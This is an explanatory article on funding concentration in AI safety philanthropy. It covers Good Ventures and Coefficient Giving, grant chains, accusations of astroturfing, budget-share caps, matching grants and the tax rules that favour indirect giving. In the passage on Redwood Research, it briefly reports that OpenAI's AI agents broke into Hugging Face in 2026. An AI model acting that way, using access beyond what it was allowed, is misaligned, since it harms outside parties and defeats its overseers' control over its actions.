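# How AI safety funders have tried to reduce their visible dominance

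## Why one dominant donor became a problem for AI safety groups

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. It includes technical research on testing and controlling those systems, policy work on how governments should regulate them, and training for people who want to do either. Much of this work is done by nonprofits that depend on donations, most of which have come from one married couple, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

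The couple have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Tuna. AI safety is one of their causes, alongside global health, animal welfare and scientific research. Good Ventures has no staff. Coefficient Giving, a separate organisation that the couple co-founded, finds and evaluates possible grants and recommends the ones it likes. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 18, 2025. For most of its history, its people worked mainly as "outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to its *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

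Open Philanthropy also advises other donors, but they give far less than the couple. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Major-Gift Fundraising* put the couple's giving on Open Philanthropy's advice at more than $4 billion. Outside donors had given more than $300 million in the two years before the organization changed its name, most of it for global health.

### One grant, from donor to grantee

In May 2025 the RAND Corporation, a large American think tank that does research for governments, received a $2.5 million grant. The grant is useful to follow because the entry on the foundation's website, Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025), lists nearly everyone involved.

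An original donor is the person or foundation whose wealth pays for a grant, whichever organisation passes it on. Here the original donors are Tuna and Moskovitz, who give through Good Ventures. The foundation held $7.94 billion in assets in June 2024, according to ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*. Yet a year earlier, its annual tax filing, *Return of Private Foundation*, reported no pay for Tuna, Moskovitz or the foundation's other officers, and no employees earning over $50,000.

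Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, recommended the gift. An adviser is one kind of intermediary, an organisation between the original donor and the group that gets the money. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* explains that the staff who investigate and recommend grants work for a company that makes no grants itself. They send their recommendations to whichever entity holds the money, which may be the Good Ventures Foundation, one of Coefficient Giving's affiliated nonprofits, or a donor-advised fund (an account at a public charity whose holder gives up the money and later advises on its use).

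Those entities have eventually approved more than 99% of the grants Coefficient Giving has recommended, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)*. The adviser's recommendation is therefore close to final, though the figure leaves out grants that staff never put forward because they knew the donor would not want them. The donor and the adviser are also closely linked, since Tuna chairs both of Coefficient Giving's boards and Moskovitz sits on both.

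The grantee is the organisation or person that ultimately receives the grant. RAND, for example, received $2.5 million that its president, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion. He split it between a technology policy training programme, RAND's graduate school, a new centre for research on China, and a fund for research useful to policymakers.

There were at least three decisions. The couple decided to put their wealth into this kind of giving, Muehlhauser decided that RAND was a good use of some of it, and Matheny decided what RAND would do with it. People talk about these as if they were one decision, and so do the organisations. Good Ventures, for example, lists Open Philanthropy as the giver in its own entry.

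An outsider may need more than one document to trace the whole chain behind a grant. In October 2023 RAND got a larger gift on the same terms, and Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) gives the sum ($10.5 million), the recommender and the uses. The foundation's tax return also lists exactly $10.5 million for RAND, but describes it only as "general support" and doesn't mention an adviser. The two entries are probably for the same gift, but it's hard to be sure because the tax year ended in June 2023, four months before the award date that Open Philanthropy published.

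### What Politico reported in 2023

For years, few people outside AI safety cared that one donor dominated its funding. More began to care in the autumn of 2023, when Congress was working out how to regulate AI and Politico published two investigations into who was advising Congress and the White House.

*The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), published in Fortune, recounted Politico's October report that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was relying on Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead on AI legislation, and each had one of these fellows working on AI or something close to it. Richard Blumenthal, who had helped to unveil a plan for licensing AI, also had one, who had come straight from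 OpenAI. Others worked at the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. This was legal, and Lazzaro pointed to a 1970 statute that lets nonprofits cover such salaries. Critics in Politico's story feared that fellows from this network would steer Congress towards long-term risks and away from rules that would bind technology companies now.

Much of the fellowship money passed through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical backgrounds for about ten weeks, helps them find a host office and then pays them for a year or two. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He agreed that Open Philanthropy had incubated the programme and provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class, but said the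 relationship was "really hands-off" and that he had run the project independently. He added that Horizon took no policy positions and let fellows and their hosts set their own agendas. Horizon also had a written policy of refusing money from donors who wanted particular policy outcomes.

That reply addresses instructions from funders but doesn't really address selection. A funder who never gives an order still chooses which programmes exist and, indirectly, what sort of person applies to them.

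In its December story, Politico reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts for the executive order on AI that President Biden signed at the end of October, especially for section 4, which required developers of powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. This account of the story comes from a hostile reader, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, in a letter to Matheny the following September, posted on the committee's website (2024). RAND's spokesman had said that RAND provided initial recommendations for some provisions, which Cruz took as an attempt to play down its role. The spokesman also defended the work as RAND's ordinary business of doing research and sharing it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023).

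In his letter, Cruz correctly said that Open Philanthropy supported both RAND and Horizon, that Horizon placed fellows at RAND, and that Matheny sat on Horizon's board. He was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money came overwhelmingly from Good Ventures, and it had itself committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Cruz also observed that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress. That is decent evidence of influence, but the official had made them publicly, in testimony to a Senate subcommittee.

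Critics disagreed about the effects of the same funding. In 2023 they feared that the network would leave AI companies too lightly regulated, but a year later Cruz thought it had produced far too much regulation. Both the earlier critics and Cruz thought the big AI companies would benefit. Neither set of facts shows a donor telling a fellow or researcher what to write. Even the Washington Examiner's critical article *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* cautioned that ties to a think tank do not prove that its donors dictated anyone's opinions.

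### The astroturfing accusation

Days after Politico's first story, Semafor's *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reported that several well-funded AI think tanks had appeared in the capital within months. Most had links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, and their funders included Moskovitz. This pattern is behind the accusation of astroturfing, which critics pressed much harder in 2025 and 2026. Astroturfing means presenting a campaign paid for by one interest as independent and widely supported.

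A Senate aide can't check every technical claim about AI, so the aide looks at who agrees. If ten separate groups all want safety tests for large models, their agreement seems to be stronger evidence than one group's support. Then the aide learns that one foundation funds all ten. Perhaps the foundation picked groups that already shared its opinion, or perhaps some of them changed their opinions to keep their grants. Either way, the aide can only count their agreement as the view of a single source.

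A formula from statistics makes the claim more precise. Suppose that *n* groups each give an honest but fallible judgement, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of *r*, where 0 means that their mistakes are unrelated and 1 means that they always make the same mistake. Averaging the *n* judgements is then as informative as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

fully independent ones. With ten groups and a correlation of 0.1, the aide has the equivalent of about five independent opinions. With a correlation of 0.5 it is fewer than two. The accusation in its pure form, that all this agreement counts as one voice, is the case where *r* equals 1.

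That is surely too strong as a rule. A shared funder can pay for groups that disagree with each other, and people with the same funder may have reached the same view separately, from the same evidence. People with different funders may also make the same mistakes if they went to the same universities and read the same blogs. But the aide could have a fair complaint even if the number is well below 1. Both sides are guessing, because nobody has measured it for AI safety groups.

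The word "astroturfing" also implies deceit, and the 2023 evidence for that is weaker. Lazzaro described the influence as covert, but Cruz cited grant pages on Open Philanthropy's own website to show that RAND had received $16 million in a year. A funder trying to hide its grants would not have published them. Still, a funder that publishes everything can leave most of the audience with the wrong impression, because very few people look up a funder's database before a meeting, and a fellow's badge or a think tank's letterhead doesn't carry the donor's name.

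### Three reasons to want more funders

An AI safety group with one dominant donor might decide it needs others because of any of three problems, which call for different remedies.

One problem is how a group with one dominant donor looks to policymakers. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that money is less interchangeable in policy work than in, say, delivering medicines, because its source affects how people receive the message. Right-of-centre groups, for example, do better with recognisably right-of-centre funders, and groups that work on European policy do better with European ones. A modest gift from a well-chosen donor could therefore do a lot for a group's reputation even if it barely changed the group's finances.

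Relying on one donor also makes it harder for a group to disagree with that donor, even if nobody makes a threat. A director who gets nearly the whole budget from one source will think twice before publishing a report the funder's staff would hate, and may not notice the hesitation. Freedom over how to spend the money helps only partly. Matheny could spend RAND's gifts as he liked, but they came in separate awards in 2023, 2024 and 2025, and each new award needed Open Philanthropy's approval.

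The same worry applies to ideas that never get started. If the only large funder is mistaken about what matters, people who see the mistake have nowhere to take their proposals. Coefficient Giving has admitted that in one such case it was slow to act on the view that better AI models were making technical safety research more valuable, and it was glad that a smaller fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had already been paying for some. To fix this, a group needs money from donors who make up their own minds, because one who follows the same adviser adds to the number of funders and the money available, but not an independent judgment.

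A group that relies on one donor can also lose the income it needs to survive if the donor's priorities change, through no fault of its own. Good Ventures does not support everything that its adviser, Coefficient Giving, considers worthwhile. Coefficient Giving gave the example of some conservative groups working on AI policy, and added that the limits on what Good Ventures would fund had shifted over time.

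Horizon shows how heavily a grantee can depend on one donor. In late 2023 Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Open Philanthropy's launch grants had given Horizon some runway, but that it now had to raise money from a wide range of sources to be sustainable. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page compiled from tax filings, lists four funders for that year. The Good Ventures Foundation gave $11.84 million and the other three gave $140,000 between them, so one donor supplied about 99% of the listed money. Horizon had spent only $2.66 million in its first year as an independent nonprofit, so the Good Ventures money would have covered more than four years at that rate. After that, Horizon would have needed more money from the same donor or an entirely different set of donors.

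RAND is in a much safer position because it has federal contracts as well as private gifts. Losing Good Ventures would presumably hurt some of its programmes but not close the institution.

Funders have said that they seek other donors partly for the sake of appearance, which people who suspect astroturfing tend to assume is the real motive. But funders have often given other reasons too. In its 2025 appeal, Coefficient Giving also cited its own blind spots, good projects that Good Ventures would not support, and a field it considered far too small for the size of the risk. It reported that many of its top grantees wanted only a minority of their money to come from any single source. A funder's stated reasons may be incomplete, but they are still evidence, and a step that makes a donor less conspicuous was not necessarily designed to do that.

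### Four tests

Since the problems differ, asking whether a group's funding is "diverse" is too vague to be much use. Four narrower tests work better.

- **Who pays?** Trace the budget back through every intermediary and find the share that comes from the largest original donor.
- **Who decides?** Count the people or teams who can approve a grant on their own judgement, and check whether the largest donor can overrule them.
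- **Could the grantee survive losing its largest funder?** Work out what would be left if that money stopped, including any money that reaches the group by another route.
- **What can an outsider see?** Check whether somebody with only public documents could answer the other three.

A group can easily pass one of these tests and fail another. A hypothetical Harbour Institute has a budget of $1 million and lists five funders on its website, each of which gave $200,000. All five are charitable funds with their own committees, each free to turn the institute down, but one donor, Ms Adler, supplies all their money.

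The institute does well on decisions, because five committees each reviewed and approved its work. It fails on payment, since every dollar comes from Adler. It also fails on survival. It could manage the loss of any one fund, which would cost it a fifth of its budget, but if Adler lost interest, it would lose all five at once. Unless the funds publish their donors' names, outsiders see five supporters and have no reason to suspect that all the money comes from one donor. The institute would even pass a rule that no funder may supply more than a quarter of its budget, if whoever applied the rule counted the names on the website.

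Alternatively, five unrelated people could each give $200,000 of their own money because the same adviser told them to. Or Adler could write a single cheque for $1 million, and the institute could say so on its front page.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides | Survival | What an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five funds, all filled by Adler | One person | Five committees | Fails if Adler stops | Five names, no Adler |
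| Five separate donors, one adviser | Five people | In practice, the adviser | Survives one donor leaving, perhaps not the adviser's change of mind | Five true names, perhaps no adviser |
| One cheque from Adler | One person | Adler | Fails if Adler stops | Everything |

The last arrangement is the most concentrated of the three and also the most transparent. The arrangement with five separate donors is harder to judge. It spreads the cost, and any of the five could ignore the adviser next year, but for now the whole budget depends on that one organisation's opinion.

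Real filings can be as hard to interpret as the invented website. For 2022, Grantable lists a $6.45 million gift to Horizon from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with the purpose "Education". That foundation holds donor-advised funds for many people, and Coefficient Giving recommends grants from one of them. Open Philanthropy was Horizon's initial funder, so it is reasonable to guess that it recommended this gift, but the entry names neither an adviser nor an original donor.

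The route a grant takes also matters for tax purposes. American public charities have to show that enough of their income comes from the public. Coefficient Giving tells grantees that money from its donor-advised funds counts towards this requirement, while money from the Good Ventures Foundation does not. So a grantee that gets $1 million through a donor-advised fund looks more broadly supported than one that gets $1 million from the foundation, even if the same staff recommended both grants.

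## Limits on one funder's share of a group's budget

A budget-share cap limits the fraction of a group's budget that any one funder may supply, so that the group depends less on a single donor. Under a cap of one half, a group with a $4 million budget takes no more than $2 million from any one funder. A grantee can set the cap by refusing money above a certain share, or a funder can set it by declining to offer more.

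Open Philanthropy had only a loose habit of limiting its share of a group's budget, though people in AI safety have often talked as if it had a firm 50% cap. The charity it grew out of, which worked closely with Good Ventures, did write down a cap, so this section starts with that charity's reasoning.

### GiveWell's written cap

GiveWell researches charities and recommends the best ones to donors. In 2013 it was growing quickly, and Good Ventures, a foundation, was interested enough in part of its research that it might have paid for that part alone. Both organisations thought GiveWell should not rely too heavily on Good Ventures for support. GiveWell's *Balancing support from Good Ventures vs. individuals* (2013) gave two reasons. If the organisations fell out, GiveWell would have to shrink painfully, and knowing this would make it hard for GiveWell to stay independent in the meantime.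 GiveWell also existed to serve many donors, and if one of them paid for most of its work, it would have less reason to care about the rest.

Its staff then proposed an unusual cap, based on the budget GiveWell would have if it had no relationship with Good Ventures. They would raise about 80% of this core budget from other donors, and Good Ventures could pay for anything beyond it through separate grants. The core would include most generalist staff, because losing them would hurt most, but not a consultant on a single cause.

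This can let one funder provide a much larger share of the total than a cap on the whole budget would. Suppose GiveWell's core work costs $2 million and its extra projects cost another $2 million. Good Ventures could pay $400,000 towards the core, or 20%, and all of the extra, which comes to 60% of the total. GiveWell would look heavily dependent, but if Good Ventures left, it could drop the extra projects and would need to find only $400,000 to carry on. However, somebody has to decide what counts as core, and a group that wants more money will be tempted to define it narrowly. GiveWell admitted that the line would be hard to draw.

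By October 2013 GiveWell had adopted a simpler rule of asking Good Ventures for no more than 20% of its operating budget. Less than two years later, it announced in *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* (2015) that it would keep the 20% limit for its work on top charities but allow 50% for the Open Philanthropy Project, the research programme that later became a separate organisation. The project had grown from a small part of the budget in 2013 to about half, so Good Ventures could now supply up to about 35% of the total.

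Even though its cap was in writing, GiveWell raised it once the work that most interested the large donor had grown. It did announce the change, so anyone who had relied on the old limit could see the new one.

Jonathan Kaufelt, a reader of the 2013 post, suggested a different protection, which he compared to palimony: Good Ventures could promise to pay GiveWell a fixed sum for a fixed number of years if they ever fell out. GiveWell replied that it had discussed the idea with Good Ventures. It said such a promise would partly solve the problem of surviving a split, but would cost Good Ventures much more and wouldn't keep GiveWell accountable to other donors. That seems right for GiveWell, which had plenty of other donors, but an exit payment may be the only protection available to a group whose work appeals to only one large funder.

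### Open Philanthropy's habit

In 2016, Open Philanthropy gave $500,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety research groups, despite strong reservations about its research. In October 2017, it gave MIRI another $3.75 million over three years. *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, the write-up of the second grant, stated that Open Philanthropy was now "aiming to support about half of MIRI's annual budget". The grant comes to $1.25 million a year, which implies a budget of around $2.5 million.

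That target applied to one grantee, and Open Philanthropy did not present it as a ceiling or say it would treat other groups the same way. It said the 2016 grant had been small because it doubted the research and worried that a large grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended, since it had made few other AI safety grants at the time. By 2017 it had made several more and was less worried about this. It did not mention dependence as a reason for keeping the 2016 grant small.

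In the 2021 interview *Holden Karnofsky on building aptitudes and kicking ass*, Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and then led Open Philanthropy, answered a listener's question about the supposed rule against supplying more than half of a nonprofit's revenue. The interview was by 80,000 Hours, a careers charity whose largest funder was Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky said the rule had always been just "a nervousness thing". Open Philanthropy already supplied more than half of the budget of many effective altruist organisations, and in some cases 95%. He had seen online claims that it refused ever to pass 50%, so that each dollar from another donor would release a dollar from Open Philanthropy. He said the story had become distorted as people repeated it.

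He thought the nervousness was justified, because a group with one funder answers to nobody else and is afraid of upsetting that funder. But he treated this as a drawback to weigh against the value of the work.

Karnofsky also described a calculation that Open Philanthropy sometimes used instead. Staff estimated how much money in the field could plausibly go to a group, worked out what fraction of that money was Open Philanthropy's, and paid that fraction of the group's budget. The fraction was often closer to two thirds than one half.

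This "fair share" has almost the opposite effect of a cap, though the two are easy to confuse. If one donor holds 90% of the money in a field, its fair share is 90%, and paying that share everywhere makes every grantee as dependent on that donor as the field is. *GiveWell and partial funding*, an essay about global health charities, used the same reasoning to argue that Good Ventures should pay more. The essay argued that because Good Ventures was so much larger than GiveWell's other donors, its fair share was probably above 80% rather than half. This is a reasonable way to divide costs among donors, but it doesn't help a group survive the loss of its main donor.

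Limits also come from grantees, as many of the top ones want only a minority of their money from one source. Coefficient Giving's October 2025 appeal didn't name these grantees or give their limits, so outsiders can't check whether any of them has kept to one. It is much easier to hold anyone to GiveWell's old policy.

### What a cap does to a budget

Let *F* be the largest funder's gift, *O* the money from everyone else, and *c* the cap, written as a fraction. The whole budget is *F* + *O*, so the cap requires

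*F* ≤ *c*(*F* + *O*).

Moving the *F* terms to one side gives *F*(1 − *c*) ≤ *cO*, and therefore

*F* ≤ *O* × *c* / (1 − *c*).

If a funder's share of a group's budget is capped at *c*, the funder can give at most *c*/(1 − *c*) dollars for each dollar from others. If others give *O* in total and the funder gives as much as it can, the budget is *O*/(1 − *c*). The table applies this to a group with a $4 million budget. The last column shows the budget after another donor, who had been giving $500,000, leaves and the funder cuts its gift to stay within the cap.

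| Cap | Most the funder can give | Least others must give | Funder's limit per outside dollar | Budget after a $500,000 donor leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One half | $2 million | $2 million | $1.00 | $3 million |
| One third | $1.33 million | $2.67 million | $0.50 | $3.25 million |
| One quarter | $1 million | $3 million | $0.33 | $3.33 million |

Suppose no funder may give more than half of a group's budget, and the largest funder gives $2 million while the other donors give $2 million in total. If a donor who gives $500,000 leaves, the others give only $1.5 million, so the largest funder has to cut its grant to $1.5 million as well. The group loses $1 million, twice what it would have lost without the cap, which was meant to protect it from losing its biggest donor.

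The largest funder could instead keep giving $2 million. Its share would rise to 57% of a $3.5 million budget, which would exceed the cap but leave the group far better off. A sensible cap would probably allow this for a year or two while the group looked for a new funder.

Tighter caps look better in the table, and they also leave a group with more money if its largest funder leaves. With a $4 million budget, the group would keep $3 million under a cap of one quarter, compared with $2 million under a cap of one half. But it has to raise that $3 million from other donors first. If it can raise only $500,000 elsewhere, a cap of one half limits its budget to $1 million, and a cap of one quarter limits it to about $667,000. Caps greatly reduce the budgets of groups with few donors, which they are supposed to help, and have very little effect on groups with many.

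Caps restrict new organisations most, because when *O* is zero the funder can give nothing, whatever the cap. A strict cap would have ruled out Open Philanthropy's launch grants to Horizon unless someone else had also contributed. Any workable cap needs an exemption for new groups, and someone then has to decide when a group stops being new.

A cap on one funder's share can leave good groups short of money. The risk is greatest for work that most donors find unfamiliar or politically awkward, where the lack of a second funder is weak evidence that the work is bad. Dealing with more donors also takes more of the director's time, since each has its own questions.

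A cap does shift some power, though. While it binds, the organisation's budget is *O*/(1 − *c*), where *O* is the total from other donors and *c* is the largest funder's maximum share. The other donors therefore effectively set the organisation's size, and the largest funder can't raise it alone. If those donors make up their own minds, the cap spreads decision-making as well as funding.

### When one dollar brings another

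The same formula explains what Coefficient Giving called implicit matches. If a grantee will take only a certain share of its budget from Good Ventures, and Good Ventures wants to give more, a new gift from someone else allows Good Ventures to increase its own. Coefficient Giving estimated that $1 from another funder could allow about $1 more from Good Ventures, and invited people giving at least $250,000 a year to AI safety to ask about such opportunities.

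The estimate holds for grantees whose limit is close to one half. A group that wants no more than a third of its budget from Good Ventures can take only 50 cents from it for each new dollar from other donors. The match also works only if the limit is what keeps Good Ventures from giving more. In 2021 Karnofsky agreed that a gift to one of Open Philanthropy's grantees had some multiplying effect, but he thought it was less than one-to-one. That makes sense if the funder's limit is flexible and it would have filled much of the gap anyway.

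Suppose a group could use $4 million and its smaller donors give $1.5 million. A funder that caps its share at half the budget adds $1.5 million, for a total of $3 million. If a new donor then gives $500,000, the funder can add another $500,000, so the new donor's gift raises the group's budget by $1 million, to the full $4 million.

A funder that cares more about the group reaching its full budget would instead have given $2.5 million at the start, to bring the total to $4 million. When the new donor arrives with $500,000, this funder cuts its own gift to $2 million. Its share falls from 62.5% to 50%, so the group is less dependent on it, but the group has no more money to spend. In effect, the new donation has freed $500,000 for the large funder to use on something else.

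In both cases, the final accounts show $2 million from the large funder and $2 million from everyone else. From those figures alone, an outsider can't tell whether the new gift doubled in value or in effect went to another organisation, and often the new donor can't tell either.

A large funder may have good reasons to give less. It may think the group would waste anything above $4 million, or it may have a better use for the money. But small funders who expect this have a reason to give elsewhere, and grantees have a reason to keep quiet about other offers, neither of which helps broaden the field's funding. Two funders can reduce the problem by talking to each other and each paying half of what they think the group should have. If one wants the group to have $4 million and the other $3 million, the group gets $3.5 million.

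Funders can also put the match in writing. Coefficient Giving has occasionally offered grantees formal one-to-one matches to encourage them to find other donors, and Jaan Tallinn, another large AI safety donor, has made matching pledges too. With a formal match, a new donor knows the ratio in advance but still can't be sure the matching money is extra, because the funder might have given it anyway.

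A matching grant also fixes the funder's share of the matched money. A funder that adds *m* dollars for each dollar from others supplies *m*/(*m* + 1) of the total, which is half at one-to-one and two thirds at two-to-one. So a generous match can attract new donors and still leave the original funder dominant.

In 2023, Open Philanthropy agreed to become more separate from EA Funds, which runs several charitable funds connected to effective altruism. As part of this change, Open Philanthropy would temporarily match donations to two of them, the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. Both had come to rely heavily on Open Philanthropy, which over the previous year had contributed a substantial part of their budgets and paid all of EA Funds' operating costs. The two organisations had also shared some resources for about two years.

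Separating from Open Philanthropy too quickly could have left the funds short of money. By default, EA Funds expected the Long-Term Future Fund to have about $720,000 and the Infrastructure Fund about $400,000. In the previous year its four funds, which also covered global health and animal welfare, had moved more than $35 million. A strict cap would have forced Open Philanthropy to cut its support to fit whatever other donors gave, while a match rewarded the funds for finding more donors.

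Open Philanthropy kept giving money for as long as the match lasted, and gave it faster when fundraising went better. The separation could make the funds' managers more independent immediately, but it could reduce their reliance on one donor's money only if the new donors kept giving after the match ended.

### The tax rule that rewards indirect giving

Grantees' limits are voluntary, unlike the requirement that American public charities draw enough of their income from the public. The Internal Revenue Service can treat a charity that fails to meet this requirement as a private foundation, which brings stricter rules and a tax on investment income. Many research and policy nonprofits avoid this by passing the public support test, which requires them to show, in a schedule to their annual tax return, that at least a third of their support over five years came from the public. A charity with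 between 10% and a third can sometimes still qualify by showing that it makes a real effort to attract public support. New charities have five years before they must pass the test.

When the IRS measures a charity's public support, it counts gifts from any one private donor (a person, company or private foundation) only up to 2% of the charity's total support. Gifts from government bodies and other publicly supported charities normally count in full.

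A group that raises $4 million a year has total support of $20 million over five years. It needs at least a third of that, $6.67 million, to count as public support, and each private donor can contribute at most $400,000 towards that figure. Suppose the Good Ventures Foundation gives $10 million and ten rich people give $1 million each. The group has kept to a cap of one half, but only $4.4 million (11 × $400,000) counts as public support. That is 22% of the total, so the group misses the one-third threshold. If all its donors were large private ones, it would need at least seventeen.

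If Tuna and Moskovitz instead gave the same $10 million through a donor-advised fund, the IRS would treat the gift as coming from the public charity that holds the account, so all $10 million would count as public support. Adding the $4 million that counts from the ten other donors would bring the total to $14 million, or 70%, and the group would pass easily.

As a safeguard, the IRS can treat a gift as the original donor's own if the donor earmarked it for the final recipient. But the holder of a donor-advised fund formally gives only advice, which the charity running the fund may reject. In 2017 the IRS and the Treasury announced that they were considering counting gifts from these funds as gifts from whoever had put the money in. Coefficient Giving's guidance to its grantees still reflects the existing treatment.

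Routing money this way may be sensible. A grantee that loses its status as a public charity becomes harder for other donors to support, and an adviser who wants it to find more donors would want to avoid that. But this route also makes it harder for outsiders to see who gave the money. A private foundation has to list each grant under its own name in a public tax return. A charity that hosts donor-advised funds also lists the groups it pays, but doesn't have to say whose account the money came from, which is why the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's gift to Horizon is so hard to trace. The tax system favours the less traceable route, even when nobody chose it for that reason.

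### Groups that depend heavily on Coefficient Giving

While many grantees were asking for a smaller share of their budgets to come from Good Ventures, some of Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grants went to groups with few or no other sources of funding.

The clearest case is Resolution, formerly called Sequent, which does theoretical and experimental research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Resolution said in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that Coefficient Giving would be its only funder at first. The grant has a base of $108 million, and a further $52 million depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing power it needs. Resolution hopes to raise larger sums from a mix of sources once it has results to show.

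A strict cap would have ruled out this grant. Even a cap of one half would have required other donors to give $108 million just to match the base. Few donors could supply that, and Resolution argued that there wasn't time to wait for them, because AI companies might build superintelligence within a few years. Coefficient Giving went from a first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks. Anyone who shares Resolution's view of the timing will find this a strong argument against caps.

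The risks of dependence are also unusually large for Resolution. It plans to pay its staff well above nonprofit and academic rates and to buy a great deal of computing power, so very few other donors could take over its budget. Coefficient Giving also keeps some influence through the conditions on the last $52 million. The phrase "sole funder to start" includes no date or percentage, so it would be disappointing if Resolution still had one funder in three years, but it wouldn't break any rule.

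Redwood Research shows why it matters who funds a group, as well as how much the group depends on that funder. Redwood works on ways to keep AI systems under control even if they try to subvert the people overseeing them. In 2026, after OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to examine the incident. Stan (2026) reported this in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, under a headline describing Redwood as a group that "runs on a $36m grant". The grant came from Coefficient Giving.

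The headline suggests heavy dependence, though the size of a grant doesn't show its share of the budget. For an investigation of OpenAI, independence from OpenAI matters most. A group that depended on contracts with several AI companies would meet a cap on one funder's share more easily, but would be a worse choice to investigate OpenAI.

The evidence on one funder's share is more direct for the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, but it comes from a critic. Wang (2026), in *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, a hostile investigation in the Stanford Review, described the institute as majority-funded by Coefficient Giving and linked to the institute's own transparency page. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* lists a grant of $10.08 million.

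Wang used the majority share as part of a longer argument. A senior adviser to the institute also leads Guidelight AI Standards, one of two nonprofits that supported an open letter in which 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. Wang took such ties as evidence of coordination. The institute's funding is very weak evidence of who organised a different nonprofit's letter. Still, Wang would have had one fewer link to cite if the published share had been a minority, and he seems to have got this one from the institute's own disclosure.

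Epoch AI, which collects data on trends in AI, lists donations of $70,000 or more in *Funders*, with amounts. Five of the gifts from Coefficient Giving add up to $34.6 million, including $22.7 million in general support. Coefficient Giving is therefore a very large donor to Epoch AI, but to work out whether it supplies more than half of the budget, a reader would also need to know the budget and the years that each gift covers.

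Open Philanthropy had no rule limiting its share of a group's budget. But the grants to these groups make it unlikely that a limit near one half now shapes where Coefficient Giving's largest sums go. It funds work that seems important when no other donor is ready to.

### Which funder a cap counts

A group that adopts a cap has to decide what counts as one funder. The easy method is to count each name on the payments as a separate funder, but the Harbour Institute could then meet the cap with five funders whose money all came from one original donor.

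An original donor's true share of a group's budget is the share it gives directly plus the share it gives through intermediaries. Each intermediary's contribution to that total is the share of the budget it supplies multiplied by the fraction of its own money that came from the donor. For example, a hypothetical group might get 45% of its budget from Good Ventures, 30% from a pooled fund (in which one team chooses grants using several donors' money) and 25% from unrelated people. No funder is named as the source of more than half the budget. But if Good Ventures supplied 60% of the pooled fund's money, its true share is 45% + (30% × 60%), or 63%.

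Before the 2023 separation, a group with grants from Open Philanthropy and EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund could honestly have listed two funders whose teams had each approved its work. But Open Philanthropy had also paid for a substantial part of the fund, and the group could not have worked out how much it depended on Open Philanthropy without knowing how large that part was.

A cap of one half works as an implicit match, because each dollar from another funder allows a dollar from Good Ventures. If funders are counted by name, the other dollar could come from a fund that Good Ventures had filled, and the couple would be matching their own money. They could pay for the group's entire budget this way, and the group would still report that half of it came from somewhere else.

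Counting only by original donor ignores who decided on the grant. A pooled fund may turn down groups that Coefficient Giving likes and support ones that it doesn't, even if most of the fund's money came from Good Ventures. But the original donor is the one to count when assessing whether a group could survive losing its largest donor.

Even a correct count of one funder's share doesn't show whether a group's other donors are reliable. *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a single dominant funder is a single point of failure. It cited the damage from the collapse of the FTX Foundation, whose money came from a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. A group that got half its budget from that foundation and half from Good Ventures would have met a 50% cap and still lost half its expected income almost overnight.

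The next wave of donors may be less independent of each other than they look. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Stan pointed out that outside scrutiny of AI companies would then depend on what those companies were worth. A safety group could have twenty such donors, each giving no more than 5% of its budget, and still lose many of them in the same year if both companies' shares fell.

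## Jaan Tallinn's grant programmes as a second source of money

An AI safety group that wants a smaller share of its budget to come from Good Ventures needs another donor who can make large grants. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has been one of the few such donors. He was among the first investors in Anthropic, and its co-founder Dario Amodei approached him in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Tallinn has nonetheless called for a moratorium on training further AI models, as Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reported in December.

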